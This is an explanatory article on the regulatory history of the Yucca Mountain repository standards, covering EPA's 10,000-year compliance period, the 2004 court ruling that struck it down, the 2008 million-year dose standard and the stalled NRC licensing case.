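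The NRC's technical staff spent more than six years on the application, with interruptions. The NRC's *Knowledge Management Roadmap of the Regulatory Development and Safety Review* gives the dates. DOE applied in June 2008 and asked to withdraw the application in March 2010. The licensing board suspended the case in September 2011, and a federal court ordered the NRC to resume in August 2013. The staff published its volume on safety after closure in October 2014 and finished the whole Safety Evaluation Report in January 2015.

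The NRC staff found one gap in DOE's impact statements, which needed more study of the effects on groundwater beyond the site boundary. DOE left that study to the NRC, which published it in 2016. The staff's evaluation is not a license, and the NRC has not issued one.

### How much of this a 10,000-year test would examine

None of the peaks in the 1994 runs falls within the first 10,000 years. Even when the containers fail on the first day and the water moves quickly, iodine doesn't peak until year 16,000. A 10,000-year dose test would have covered at most the first traces of iodine and carbon-14.

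A cumulative release test would have been no better at accounting for later doses. In DOE's fuller 1993 assessment, all of the release over 10,000 years was carbon-14 escaping as gas. Technetium and neptunium, which account for the largest later doses, would so have had almost no effect on whether the repository passed.

Under the 2001 design, the test would have covered the risk from volcanoes and very little else. The solubility of neptunium, the speed of the groundwater and the dose after the containers failed would not have affected the result. *Projections of peak dose*, a section of NRC's earlier rule, still required DOE to calculate the later peak and publish it in the environmental impact statement, but no limit applied to it.

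Ending the forecast early doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. The Academy's committee observed that uncertainty about how long the containers will last may matter more in the first 10,000 years than around year 100,000. Waste can leave the containers before year 10,000 if they last 5,000 years, but not if they last 15,000. In the 1994 model, the same difference would move the technetium peak by 10,000 years and hardly change its size.

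## Why did EPA keep the 10,000-year limit, and why did the court strike it down?

EPA kept the limit because it doubted that anyone could forecast people's exposure to radiation much further ahead, and because it wanted Yucca Mountain to have the same compliance period as its other waste rules. The court struck the limit down because Congress had told EPA to base the standard on the National Academy of Sciences' advice, and the Academy had advised against stopping at 10,000 years. The judges did not decide whether 10,000 years was too short.

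In section 801 of the *Energy Policy Act of 1992*, Congress required EPA to commission a study from the Academy and then, within a year of receiving it, issue a standard "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's findings and recommendations. The standard had to cap the yearly dose to individual members of the public, so a cap on total releases would not have been enough. Section 801 does not specify how long the cap should apply.

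Congress asked the Academy whether a dose limit for individuals would protect the general public, whether people could be relied on to guard the site indefinitely, and whether scientists could predict the chance that someone would break into the repository over 10,000 years. The Academy's committee answered yes to the first question, provided that people accept very low doses as a negligible risk, and no to the other two. EPA later used the 10,000-year figure in the third question as part of its defense.

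In a letter reprinted in the National Research Council's *Congressional Mandate*, Senator Bennett Johnston wrote that Congress considered the Academy the best qualified body to advise EPA. It was less clear how far the advice would bind EPA. The House and Senate negotiators who settled the bill's final text wrote that the Academy would give "expert scientific guidance" and that EPA would keep its discretion. But the bill's phrase "based upon and consistent with" sounds stronger than guidance, and the lawsuit depended on how much more it required of EPA.

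### What the Academy's committee advised

The committee worked under the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, and invited more than fifty scientists and engineers to five open meetings. Its report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), recommends that compliance "be measured at the time of peak risk, whenever it occurs", provided the geology is still stable enough to forecast at that time. The committee expected it to remain so for about a million years.

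The National Research Council's chapter *Protecting Human Health* argues by elimination. The committee could think of three reasons for a regulator to set a time limit. The regulator might decide, as a matter of policy, that people after a certain date need no protection, or it might find forecasts beyond that date too uncertain, or it might expect no significant harm after that date. The committee declined to address the policy decision and examined the two technical claims.

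The claim about harm was easy to rebut, since some of the important exposures at Yucca Mountain might not happen for several hundred thousand years. The claim about uncertainty was harder to rebut. The National Academies explained that geologists are used to working with long spans of time, and that much of their uncertainty about the site doesn't depend on the date. They can't drill everywhere, so they have to estimate the properties of the rock between samples, and those estimates are as uncertain for year 100 as for year 500,000. The committee also thought that changes in surface climate would probably have little effect on a repository so deep. That looks optimistic in hindsight, given how much more water the NRC later told DOE to assume after year 10,000.

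The committee thought performance assessments could support a reasonable level of confidence about whether a repository would exceed a limit, though it did not claim that anyone could predict what the repository would do. It warned that a mistaken picture of how the site works could invalidate a whole assessment and be difficult or impossible to detect. Such a mistake could ruin a 10,000-year forecast as easily as a longer one.

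The National Research Council found "no scientific basis" for a limit of 10,000 years "or any other value". It added that such a limit might be inconsistent with protecting public health. It also repeated a complaint from a 1983 Council study that EPA's time limit "makes compliance rather easy".

One sentence in the same chapter describes the recommended period as limited by how far ahead scientists can predict both the geology and "the distribution of local and global populations". Elsewhere on the same page, the committee put the limit for predicting human activity at a few hundred years, so the sentence, taken literally, would end the compliance period before year 1,000. The committee can hardly have meant that, because its executive summary and its chapter on compliance mention only the geology. The court's discussion of the compliance period doesn't quote the sentence.

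The committee also acknowledged that the choice of a period "has policy aspects that we have not addressed". For example, EPA might want one consistent policy for all long-lived hazardous waste, radioactive or not. The committee left fairness between generations to "social judgment" too. Even if science gives no reason to stop the test at year 10,000, EPA should test the peak only if the people alive then deserve protection. The committee wrote as if they did, but it had declined to examine the opposite view.

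(The committee wasn't unanimous about everything. According to *National Academy of Sciences Research Council Issues Recommendations* (1995), a news report, one member, Thomas Pigford, considered its methods for estimating people's exposure unscientific and too lenient.)

### How EPA read its instructions

EPA (1999) published its proposal in August 1999, three years past its deadline. It invited comments on two compliance periods, one that ran to the peak dose and a fixed period of 10,000 years, which it preferred. DOE supported the fixed period and called anything much longer "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". Nevada and the Academy wanted the limit to apply at the peak. The Academy also told EPA which parts of the proposal it thought were inconsistent with its own recommendations.

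In the final rule, EPA (2001) treated the Academy's report as highly influential but not binding. Congress had let the Academy address any question it liked. EPA argued that if every answer were binding, the Academy could in effect write the whole standard, and the public comment that Congress also required would be pointless. EPA added that giving so much power to people outside the government might violate the Constitution. The Academy itself had told Congress that it would not set a standard.

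These are good arguments that EPA didn't have to copy every recommendation, but they don't show that it could reject whichever ones it liked. Even the commenters who thought EPA had strayed too far generally accepted that it could depart from the advice where the committee had identified a policy choice or had been unsure. EPA also claimed to give the Academy's views the most weight on scientific questions. Peterson, Kastenberg and Corradini described the Academy's recommendations as generally consistent with EPA's standard, with important differences over the compliance period.

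### EPA's five reasons for 10,000 years

The main objection to the 10,000-year limit was that DOE expected the containers and shields to keep most radionuclides away from populated areas for that long. EPA conceded that this alone seemed to call for a longer period "to be protective", but gave five reasons for keeping the limit.

One reason was consistency with EPA's rules for other hazardous waste. A company that injects such waste into a deep well must show that the fluid won't migrate for 10,000 years. Some of this waste, such as heavy metals, can stay hazardous forever, so it may seem odd to test radioactive waste, which decays, over a longer period. This was the policy reason with the best support, because the Academy had mentioned that EPA might legitimately want this kind of consistency.

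But EPA had chosen 10,000 years for the wells partly to match the periods in the nuclear waste rules, so using the wells to justify the nuclear limit is partly circular. EPA's practice also wasn't uniform. For other kinds of land disposal, it let the period depend on the waste and the site, which is closer to what the Academy had recommended for Yucca Mountain.

EPA also wanted to match Part 191, its general standard for repositories, which since 1993 had limited doses for 10,000 years. The compliance period for spent fuel would then be the same wherever DOE buried it. But Congress had exempted Yucca Mountain from Part 191 and ordered separate advice about the site. The committee described the compliance period as "perhaps the most significant difference" between its recommendations and Part 191. By matching Part 191, EPA adopted the 10,000-year limit that the committee had rejected.

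EPA's original reasons for the 10,000-year limit in Part 191 also applied poorly to Yucca Mountain. There were no longer several sites to compare, and the Academy expected the site's geology to stay stable for about a million years.

EPA also defended the limit by pointing out that many repository programs in other countries used 10,000 years. This is some evidence that regulators found the figure workable, but it doesn't show that the figure suits a site where the dose peaks later. International guidance was mixed. The committee quoted an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) principle that waste should cause no predictable future risk "that would not be acceptable today". EPA cited a different IAEA document, from 1994, expressing doubt that anyone could reliably model human behavior and conditions at the surface beyond 10,000 years.

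EPA then objected that no national or international program had ever regulated radiation as far into the future as the peak dose might occur, and it found this lack of precedent "very persuasive". But Congress had ordered a special standard for a single site and asked for new scientific advice on it, so an unusual rule was likely. A regulator has good reason to apply a new kind of test carefully, but its novelty is a weak reason not to test the years when the dose could be highest.

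EPA also argued that a 10,000-year test emphasizes things people can control, such as the containers and the tunnel layout, and that better engineering might reduce the later peak as well as delay it. DOE's 1994 calculations give little support to the idea that engineering would reduce the peak, because in those calculations a 10,000-year container barely lowered it. Under a 10,000-year test, DOE would gain nothing from reducing the later peak. A limit at the peak would also encourage good engineering, and it would favor designs that reduce the dose over designs that only postpone it.

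EPA relied most on the remaining reason, uncertainty. It accepted that scientists could set bounds on how the repository and the surrounding rock would behave for a very long time, but its main doubt was about the people. It expected the area to stay much as it is for the next 10,000 years, because the Sierra Nevada keeps rain away. But several ice ages would occur over hundreds of thousands of years, and EPA saw no factual basis for describing how people would live near Yucca Mountain in a glacial climate. It added that 10,000 years is already twice as long as recorded history, and that humans could even evolve over a million years.

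The committee had largely answered this. It agreed that nobody can predict how people will live in the distant future, but it thought such predictions fail after a few hundred years at most, so the problem is as serious for a 10,000-year standard as for a million-year one. It proposed that EPA fix the assumptions by rule, and EPA did so by telling DOE to assume that society, technology and human biology stay as they are now. Once a rule fixes what the person at the well eats and drinks, ignorance about future diets no longer makes the dose in year 300,000 harder to calculate than the dose in year 9,000. One can still doubt, for either year, whether the calculated dose describes anything that will happen to a real person.

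EPA's argument about proof was stronger. To grant a license, the NRC has to decide whether DOE has provided enough evidence of compliance, and EPA knew of no policy basis for deciding how much confidence to demand about doses hundreds of thousands of years away. It also warned that applying a strict limit, set at today's level of acceptable risk, would ignore the uncertainty that had accumulated by then. These are real difficulties, and they might justify a different limit for the later years or a lower burden of proof, but it is much harder to see how they justify having no limit at all.

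### Later doses that DOE only had to report

The rule did require DOE to calculate the peak dose after year 10,000, for as long as the geology stayed stable, and to publish it in the environmental impact statement for the repository. But under the rule, "no regulatory standard" applied to the result.

EPA treated accidental drilling the same way. DOE had to work out when a driller could first break into a container. If that was within 10,000 years, the resulting dose to the person at the well could not exceed 15 mrem a year. If it was later, DOE only had to publish the dose. DOE estimated about 30,000 years in its 2002 impact statement, so no limit applied to the drilling dose.

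EPA regarded the later figures as an "indicator" of the repository's performance. It thought they would give a more complete picture but were not good enough to decide a license. This was somewhat reasonable, because an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten is a poor basis for passing or failing a repository at exactly 15 mrem. The public can still learn from such an estimate whether to expect a dose near 1 mrem or near 1,000. The figures were also available in time to influence the political decisions. DOE recommended the site to the President on the basis of a final impact statement, and in 2002 Congress approved it over Nevada's formal objection.

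Publishing the peak dose can inform people, but it could not have stopped the NRC from granting a license. NIRS reported a mean peak dose of about 600 mrem a year, which is 40 times the 15 mrem limit. Under the 2001 rule, DOE could have published that figure and still met the dose standard.

### How the court reasoned

Nevada and several environmental groups sued EPA over the compliance period. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, also sued because it thought EPA's separate limits on ground water contamination were unnecessary and unlawful. The court heard the cases together under the Institute's name, though the ruling is best known for Nevada's victory.

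To sue in federal court, someone has to show an injury that is "actual or imminent", which is hard when the radiation may not arrive for thousands of years. The D.C. Circuit relied on Ed Goedhart, a member of two of the groups that sued, who lived and worked 18 miles from Yucca Mountain. The judges held that living next to land where the government planned to bury 70,000 metric tons of radioactive waste was injury enough. This holding allowed a present-day neighbor to challenge a rule that would mainly affect people in the distant future.

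The judges then applied a two-step test from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision. At step one, a court asks whether Congress has clearly answered the question in dispute. If it has, the court enforces that answer. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, the court asks at step two whether the agency's reading is reasonable. The reading doesn't have to be the best one, so the agency usually wins at step two.

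At step one, the court decided that "based upon and consistent with" was ambiguous. It had held in earlier cases that "based on" doesn't mean "based only on", though an agency may not abandon the required basis, and that "consistent with" requires compatibility, not an exact match. The negotiators' statement about EPA's discretion also supported a flexible reading. EPA therefore did not have to copy the Academy's recommendations.

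EPA argued that Congress itself had chosen 10,000 years. Congress had used that figure in its question about break-ins, and it had named no other period even though the First Circuit had already upheld 10,000 years in the general standard. The judges disagreed. Section 801 required EPA to follow the Academy's advice when choosing the period, so the absence of a number did not show that Congress approved of the old one.

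The case therefore depended on whether anyone could reasonably describe the 10,000-year period as "based upon and consistent with" the Academy's advice. The court decided that no one could, and quoted many passages in which the committee recommended testing at the peak, along with those in which it rejected 10,000 years. EPA had also weakened its case by introducing its conclusion with the words "Despite NAS's recommendation" (NAS is the National Academy of Sciences).

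The judges compared the case with *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Daley* (2000). The law in that case required fishing quotas to be consistent with a conservation plan, and the agency had set a quota with only an 18% chance of meeting the plan's target. The court had rejected that quota at step two. It found EPA's position just as unreasonable and wrote that the rule could stand only in a world where "based upon" means "in disregard of".

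EPA defended its rule as a reasonable reading. Its lawyers noted that the committee had acknowledged "policy aspects". The judges called this "far too thin a reed", because the committee had still recommended testing at the peak. EPA also cited the committee's view that nobody can predict human activity far ahead. This argument also failed, because the committee had considered that uncertainty and rejected the 10,000-year limit anyway.

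As a last defense, EPA's lawyer claimed at oral argument that the rule was consistent with the Academy's advice because it required DOE to project and publish the peak dose, even if the peak came after 10,000 years. The D.C. Circuit allowed that this provision might be "a nod to NAS". But the Academy had recommended testing compliance at the peak, and EPA's rule set no limit for DOE to meet then.

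The court had some reason to reject EPA's policy argument. The committee had acknowledged in its executive summary that, on policy issues, the final rule "could differ markedly" from its suggestions, but EPA made little use of that room. The committee had declined to consider whether a regulator might decide that people after a certain date need no protection. EPA never made that argument, which would have been hard to defend in public. It argued mainly that long forecasts are too uncertain, and the committee had clearly concluded otherwise. Consistency with other hazardous waste rules was the kind of policy reason the committee had in mind, but by itself it was a weak basis for choosing a period that the committee had expressly rejected.

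### What kind of rule might have survived

The court hinted that "this might be a very different case" if EPA had started from the peak dose and then made adjustments for policy concerns the Academy had not considered. The judges didn't say how large the adjustments could be, and the remark is not binding because no such rule was before them.

Better drafting alone would probably not have saved the 10,000-year limit. The judges also objected to the result, calling it "dramatically different" from the Academy's recommendation. That result would have been the same if EPA had started its explanation with the peak dose and then cited policy concerns to shorten the period to 10,000 years. A cutoff at 100,000 years might have met the same objection, because the Academy's committee had also rejected "any other value" and thought the peak might come even later.

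EPA would have been safer extending the period to the peak and adjusting something the committee had left to the agency. The committee had not recommended an acceptable level of risk, so EPA could choose the limit itself. It had also concluded that assumptions about how future people live and are exposed were a policy decision for EPA. Either choice could make the standard much easier or harder to meet without excluding the worst years from the test.

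The court canceled EPA's rule, and the NRC licensing rule that incorporated it, only as far as they set a 10,000-year period. It left in place the 15 mrem limit and the location of the hypothetical person about 18 kilometers from the repository, although Nevada had also challenged that location. Nevada lost its claim that Congress had violated the Constitution by singling the state out, and the Nuclear Energy Institute lost its challenge over ground water. EPA could either write a new standard consistent with the Academy's advice or ask Congress for permission to depart from it. In September 2004 the D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case.

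### What the court left undecided

Nevada also argued that the choice of a 10,000-year period was "arbitrary and capricious", the general ground on which courts strike down agency decisions that lack a reasoned basis. The D.C. Circuit did not rule on this claim, because the conflict with section 801 was enough to decide the case.

The judges enforced Congress's choice of adviser. If the Academy had recommended 10,000 years, the same reasoning would have supported EPA's rule. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that 10,000 years is an unreasonable period for a waste standard, or that people living at the time of the peak have a legal right to protection. It rests on section 801, which covers only Yucca Mountain, so it doesn't contradict the First Circuit's 1987 ruling or affect the 10,000-year period for WIPP.

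It is hard to know whether the claim that the 10,000-year limit was arbitrary would have succeeded. The First Circuit had accepted similar reasons for the cumulative limit, and courts tend to defer to agencies on difficult forecasts. But EPA's comparison with injection wells was partly circular, and its argument about human behavior would also count against a 1,000-year standard.

Congress could also have overridden the ruling. The court wrote that departures from section 801 were up to Congress, "not EPA and not this court". A short law authorizing a 10,000-year period would have removed the legal problem, but members would have had to vote openly for a limit that might expire before doses peaked. EPA revised the standard instead.

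In 2024 the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may no longer accept an agency's reading just because the wording is ambiguous and the reading is reasonable. This does little to weaken the 2004 decision, because EPA lost even under *Chevron*, which favored agencies more, and would presumably lose under the new test too.

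The change could matter more for the kind of compromise the court hinted at in 2004. Under *Chevron*, EPA could have defended a partial departure from the Academy's advice by arguing that it rested on a reasonable reading of "based upon and consistent with". Today a court would first decide for itself how much departure those words allow. EPA could still argue that it has some discretion, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress can give an agency discretion within limits, and section 801 leaves it to EPA to set the standard. It is uncertain how widely a court would now draw those limits.

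## How does the million-year standard work?

The standard limits the dose to the person at the well to 15 mrem a year for the first 10,000 years after disposal, and to 100 mrem a year from then until year one million. DOE has to show that the mean of its projected doses stays under both limits. EPA published the rule in October 2008, and it took effect a month later.

The same two limits now apply to accidental drilling, however late it becomes possible. If a driller hits the waste in year 200,000, the earliest this could happen according to DOE's license application, the dose must stay under 100 mrem a year.

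Some commenters urged EPA to keep the 10,000-year period and defend it better, because they read the 2004 ruling as a guide to doing so. EPA replied that it couldn't see how to reconcile its old policy reasons with the Academy's advice. So it extended the period and accounted for uncertainty through the size of the later limit and the instructions for the calculation.

### The weaker proposal of 2005

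In August 2005, EPA had proposed a limit of 350 mrem a year for the period after the first 10,000 years, with compliance judged by the median of the simulations. For the first 10,000 years, it kept the limit of 15 mrem a year and continued to judge compliance by the mean.

The 350 mrem figure came from differences in natural background radiation, which comes from rocks, cosmic rays and radon gas. EPA estimated that people in Colorado receive about 350 mrem a year more than people in Amargosa Valley. A person at the well who received the full 350 mrem from the repository would therefore get about as much radiation in total as a Coloradan gets from nature.

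Most commenters opposed the proposal, and many objected that natural radiation doesn't show how much extra radiation from a man-made facility is safe. The estimates of background radiation were also unreliable. Indoor radon, the largest part of the background dose, varies by building, and commenters told EPA that about 90% of Amargosa Valley's residents live in mobile homes. Experts also disagree about how to convert radon levels into doses, and most of the data dated from the early 1990s. EPA abandoned the method.

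That was the right decision, and better data wouldn't have fixed the proposal. Background radiation in the United States ranges from about 100 to 1,000 mrem a year, so EPA could have justified a very different limit by choosing a different state for the comparison.

### Mean or median

EPA had preferred the median because a few extreme simulations can dominate a mean, especially if analysts have made many cautious assumptions. The invented results below, in mrem a year, show how much the choice between mean and median can matter.

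| Simulation | Year 200,000 | Year 400,000 | Year 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 120 | 100 |
| E | 300 | 700 | 250 |
| **Mean** | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| **Median** | 60 | 90 | 80 |

This repository fails the 2008 rule because its mean dose peaks at 200 mrem, above the limit of 100. It passes the 2005 proposal, which limited the median to 350, because its median never exceeds 90. It would also pass if EPA had changed only the statistic, since a mean of 200 is below 350, or only the limit, since a median of 90 is below 100. NIRS reported that the peak doses in DOE's 2001 assessment were about 600 mrem for the mean and about 200 mrem for the median. Those doses would also have met the 2005 proposal, but the mean is six times the 2008 limit.

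The mean overstates the danger if a result like simulation E comes from something the analysts exaggerated. But if the rock might really behave that way, the median doesn't reflect a one in five chance of a high dose. EPA didn't try to settle which measure was better. It adopted the mean because the Academy's committee had recommended it and the law required EPA to be consistent with the committee.

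The mean can also make a repository look safer than it is. DOE averages the simulated doses for each date and compares the highest average with the limit. Suppose each of five simulations gives someone 300 mrem a year in a different period, and no dose at other times. The mean in each of those periods is 60 mrem and the median is zero, so the repository passes, although every simulation includes a period at three times the limit. For a person living at a known date, 60 mrem is a fair measure of risk, because that person has a one in five chance of receiving 300, but it doesn't show that someone, at some date, will receive 300.

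The same goes for container failures. Scattered failure dates lower the yearly dose only if the containers actually fail at different times. If they all fail together and the analysts just don't know when, averaging over the possible dates lowers the projected peak but not the dose anyone will receive.

### Why 100 mrem?

EPA chose 100 mrem a year mainly because it is already the usual limit for exposing the public to radiation. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body whose advice many governments follow, recommended that limit in 1990. The commission based it on estimates of harm to health and on the dose people receive from natural sources, which is also about 100 mrem a year excluding radon. EPA reasoned that a dose limit considered protective today would also protect people in the far future.

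EPA estimated that a dose of 100 mrem carries about a 1 in 17,000 chance of fatal cancer. For someone who received that dose every year for 70 years, the chance would be about 1 in 250. EPA warned against taking such figures literally for the distant future, because cancer rates and medicine will change.

EPA also argued that 15 mrem was too fine a distinction for a forecast of hundreds of thousands of years. Some commenters denied that uncertainty grows with time, so EPA tested this with a simplified model of the site. EPA assumed that just enough containers had failed to give a mean dose of 15 mrem in year 10,000, allowed no further failures, and ran the model until the dose peaked. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the projected doses grew about a hundredfold.

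This is limited evidence for EPA's view. A gap measured in millirem widens when doses rise, even if the forecast is proportionally just as accurate. The model also left out later container failures, so it can't be used to test the committee's point that uncertainty about the containers may matter more in the early years.

Commenters also objected that the 100 mrem limit is meant to cover a person's exposure from all man-made sources combined, with a few exceptions such as medical treatment. Regulators normally allow each facility only a share of it, and EPA's 15 mrem limit follows that practice. EPA replied that other sources near Yucca Mountain are negligible, and that DOE must assume present conditions continue. It added that NRC rules let a single licensee expose the public to up to 100 mrem a year, though it acknowledged that some nuclear facilities face lower limits.

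The reply about other sources doesn't explain why the limit loosens after year 10,000. If the repository can be allotted the whole 100 mrem because nothing else nearby emits much, the same reasoning applies in year 5,000 as in year 50,000. The case for the looser limit therefore depends on uncertainty.

Others argued that the Academy's report and the 2004 ruling required EPA to apply 15 mrem for the whole million years. EPA had a stronger answer to this argument, because the committee had explicitly declined to recommend a level of risk. EPA also cited Robert Fri, the committee's former chair, who testified to the Senate in a personal capacity in 2006. Fri pointed out that the length of the period and the choice of person to protect are linked. EPA's hypothetical person always lives where the water is most contaminated, while the committee had preferred a less cautious method that considered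 how likely anyone was to be exposed. Fri thought that combining EPA's person with a 15 mrem limit for a million years risked "excessive conservatism".

Fri's argument supports a higher limit but not any particular number, and Fri didn't propose one. EPA could also have dealt with the problem by changing the hypothetical person.

DOE gets a second allowance as well. EPA wrote that the NRC shouldn't demand the same level of confidence in a million-year projection as in a 10,000-year one. So DOE has to meet a looser limit in the later period and may do so with weaker evidence, both on account of the same uncertainty. Either might be reasonable, but EPA didn't calculate how much allowance the uncertainty justified in total. (Whether people in the far future are owed the same protection as people today is a separate question.)

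The 15 mrem limit may now have little effect. EPA thought it could be "highly unlikely, if not impossible" for a repository to exceed 15 mrem early without also exceeding 100 mrem later. It kept the early limit in case containers fail sooner than DOE expects, and to make clear that Yucca Mountain had to meet at least the same standard as WIPP.

### Which events DOE may ignore

EPA kept the cutoff for unlikely events at 1 chance in 100 million per year. An event below that cutoff has at most a 0.01% chance of happening in 10,000 years and at most a 1% chance in a million years.

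Some commenters wanted EPA to lower the cutoff to 1 in 10 billion, because the compliance period had become 100 times longer. Others wanted no cutoff at all, since the simulation already gives unlikely events little weight. EPA replied that the Earth is only 4.6 billion years old, so an event with a yearly chance of 1 in 10 billion would probably not have happened in the planet's history. The rock at Yucca Mountain is little more than 10 million years old, so nobody could estimate the probability of such an event from the site's record.

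EPA was right about the lack of evidence, but the cutoff could still exclude something important. Suppose an event with a probability just below the cutoff would contaminate the ground water for the rest of the million years. By the end of the period, there is nearly a 1% chance that it has happened. If it gave the person at the well 1,000 mrem a year, it would add about 10 mrem to the mean annual dose. At 10,000 mrem a year, it would add about 100 mrem, the entire limit. So the cutoff is safe for a moderate accident, but less safe for an extreme one or for many moderate ones.

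Whether DOE has to include volcanoes depends on the choice of estimate. Researchers' estimates of the yearly chance that a volcano disrupts the repository range from 1 in a million to about 1 in 2 billion, and the cutoff for including an event falls within that range. EPA let DOE ignore the enormous eruptions that formed the mountain 12 to 14 million years ago, because nothing like them has happened there for about 10 million years.

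DOE may also leave out a more likely event or process if doing so wouldn't significantly change the results for the first 10,000 years. This exclusion is riskier, because a process too slow to matter by year 10,000 could be the main source of the dose in year 500,000. The old 10,000-year compliance period therefore still affects what the million-year simulation includes.

### What DOE must include after year 10,000

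To fill that gap, EPA listed four processes that DOE must include in the later period, regardless of their effect in the first 10,000 years. The probability cutoff still applies to earthquakes and volcanoes.

| Process | What DOE must include | What DOE may simplify |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Damage to tunnels and containers, and a rise in the water table | It may omit the water table if the NRC finds the effect insignificant |
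| Volcanoes | Molten rock that enters the repository | It may omit eruptions that miss the repository |
| Climate | Extra water flowing through the repository | It may assume a constant climate |
| General corrosion | Gradual thinning of the metal barriers | It may assume a constant rate |

EPA added corrosion because it expected corrosion to be the main cause of large breaches in the containers. A large breach releases waste much faster than a small hole does, and can determine when the peak occurs and how large it is. Commenters pointed out that DOE had little data on how the metals corrode. EPA accepted that DOE was extrapolating from short laboratory tests and left DOE to defend its estimates to the NRC.

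EPA considered letting the NRC add other processes that might significantly affect the peak, but decided that the search would become too speculative. DOE had checked the processes it left out and reported that none would matter over the longer period. Some slow down as the repository cools, for example, and others do less damage than a process already in the simulation. That sounds plausible, but DOE had an interest in the answer, and it would have been safer to let the NRC add a process if DOE was wrong.

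The climate rule replaces a series of ice ages and warmer periods with one steady climate in each simulation. EPA described the result as essentially a glacial transition lasting 990,000 years. EPA left the amount of water to NRC, which first proposed that between 13 and 64 millimeters a year would reach the repository, with a mean of 32. After public comments, NRC widened the range and raised the mean to 37. Each simulation draws one value from the range and holds it constant.

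Some commenters said that changes in climate could matter more than the average climate, because a repository may respond sharply to a wet period. Others cited research suggesting that human influence on the climate will delay the next ice age by about 500,000 years, in which case today's dry conditions would be a better guide. EPA answered that nobody can predict the timing of such changes and that more research wouldn't remove the problem. A permanently wetter climate is probably a cautious assumption on average. But the standard limits the dose in the worst year, and assuming steady rainfall leaves out the case where many containers are open during an unusually wet year.

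DOE must still hold its assumptions about people constant, so the person at the well in year 900,000 lives like a resident of Amargosa Valley in 2008, when DOE applied for its license, even though the climate is much wetter. This combination isn't realistic, because farmers in a wetter valley might irrigate less or grow different crops, but it lets DOE and its opponents argue from the same assumptions about that person.

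### Why stop at one million years?

The Academy's committee had expected the geology to stay predictable for "on the order of" one million years. Some commenters thought this could mean up to ten million. EPA conceded that the true figure is unknowable, but wanted a fixed date to keep the licensing case from becoming a prolonged argument about whether the peak dose fell within the period.

EPA also had geological reasons for choosing a million years. The rock on either side of the nearest significant fault moves by about 0.02 millimeters a year. That adds up to 20 centimeters in 10,000 years, which hardly matters, but 20 meters in a million years, which could start to undermine the models. Volcanic activity near the site came in clusters about 1 million and 4 million years ago, so the record is long enough to estimate how often it happens. EPA also checked that the period was long enough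 to include doses from late accidents. Ground water takes thousands of years to reach the well, so if an earthquake broke containers in year 800,000, the dose would still arrive before the period ended.

One million years is still a truncation. The half-lives given earlier imply that about 4% of the technetium-99, 72% of the neptunium-237 and 96% of the iodine-129 would remain by then, including whatever had leaked out. A repository whose dose was still rising in year one million would pass as long as the mean dose was below 100 mrem on that date. EPA recognized that the dose might peak after the geology stopped being predictable. It chose the cutoff because it thought later forecasts would not be useful, not because the waste would be harmless by then.

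EPA had also justified the 10,000-year limit by the difficulty of forecasting. The million-year limit has much better support, because it is based on evidence about how long the site's geology is likely to stay stable, and all the peaks in DOE's 1994 calculations fall within it. It is also much harder to avoid by delaying the dose, because a container that lasts an extra 10,000 years would not push a peak in year 100,000 or year 630,000 past the limit.

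### The ground water limit stayed at 10,000 years

The 2001 standard also set separate limits on ground water contamination, and these still expire after 10,000 years. Many commenters asked EPA to extend them to the peak. EPA refused to consider the request because it had not proposed any change to those limits and didn't think the court had required one. The court had based its ruling on the Academy's advice, which included no recommendation about the ground water limits.

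EPA's legal argument is sound, but it only shows that EPA was free to leave the limits unchanged. It isn't a reason to think that ground water needs no separate protection after year 10,000, when most of the contamination would arrive.

The limits are also easy to meet before then. When testing compliance, DOE can ignore any event with less than 1 chance in 100,000 per year, which by its own estimate excludes volcanoes. Unless some containers fail early, there may be almost no contamination to measure against the limits. After year 10,000, contaminated water counts only as part of the dose that one person receives from all sources of exposure to the waste, which is limited to 100 mrem.

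### The license that nobody has decided

The NRC had to align its licensing rules with EPA's standard, and did so in a rule that took effect in April 2009. It adopted EPA's 100 mrem limit and its use of the mean, and required DOE to estimate how far an earthquake might raise the water table. More than 3,000 people had sent the NRC nearly identical letters calling the limits EPA proposed in 2005 inadequate.

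DOE applied for its license four months before EPA published the final limits. The application ran to 8,600 pages, according to the American Institute of Physics. Nevada sued over the new EPA standard later that year, but no court appears to have decided whether the 100 mrem limit is lawful.

The licensing case stalled for other reasons. When DOE asked to withdraw the application, it said it did "not intend ever to refile", according to AIP. The NRC's licensing board refused to let it withdraw, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal* explains, but the NRC then suspended the case, citing a lack of money. The D.C. Circuit ordered the NRC to resume, while acknowledging that the remaining funds wouldn't be enough to finish.

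They did pay for the rest of the staff's safety review. The Congressional Research Service reports that the staff found DOE's application met all the requirements except those for land ownership and certain water rights. Nevada's State Engineer had refused DOE's applications for permanent water rights, which led to further litigation.

The staff accepted DOE's case that the repository would meet the million-year standard, but opponents never got to challenge that finding at a full hearing. Before the suspension, three-judge panels that included engineers and scientists as well as lawyers had admitted about 300 disputed issues, according to NRC. The hearing must finish before the agency can decide on a license, according to NRC's *High-Level Waste Disposal*. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects tried to end the case by asking the NRC to lift the suspension and consider three motions against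 the application, based on what the state considers serious safety flaws, but the NRC declined.

### The position in 2026

In 2026 the federal government began looking beyond Yucca Mountain, with DOE inviting states to volunteer for "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses" that could include permanent waste disposal. In January the Nevada Commission on Nuclear Projects (2026) welcomed the invitation as a further sign that Yucca Mountain was not a viable site, and urged Congress to start a new search. On July 28, after reviewing 28 applications from 26 states, DOE named Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho as possible hosts, the Pahrump Valley Times reported in *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*. The agreements with these states are preliminary.

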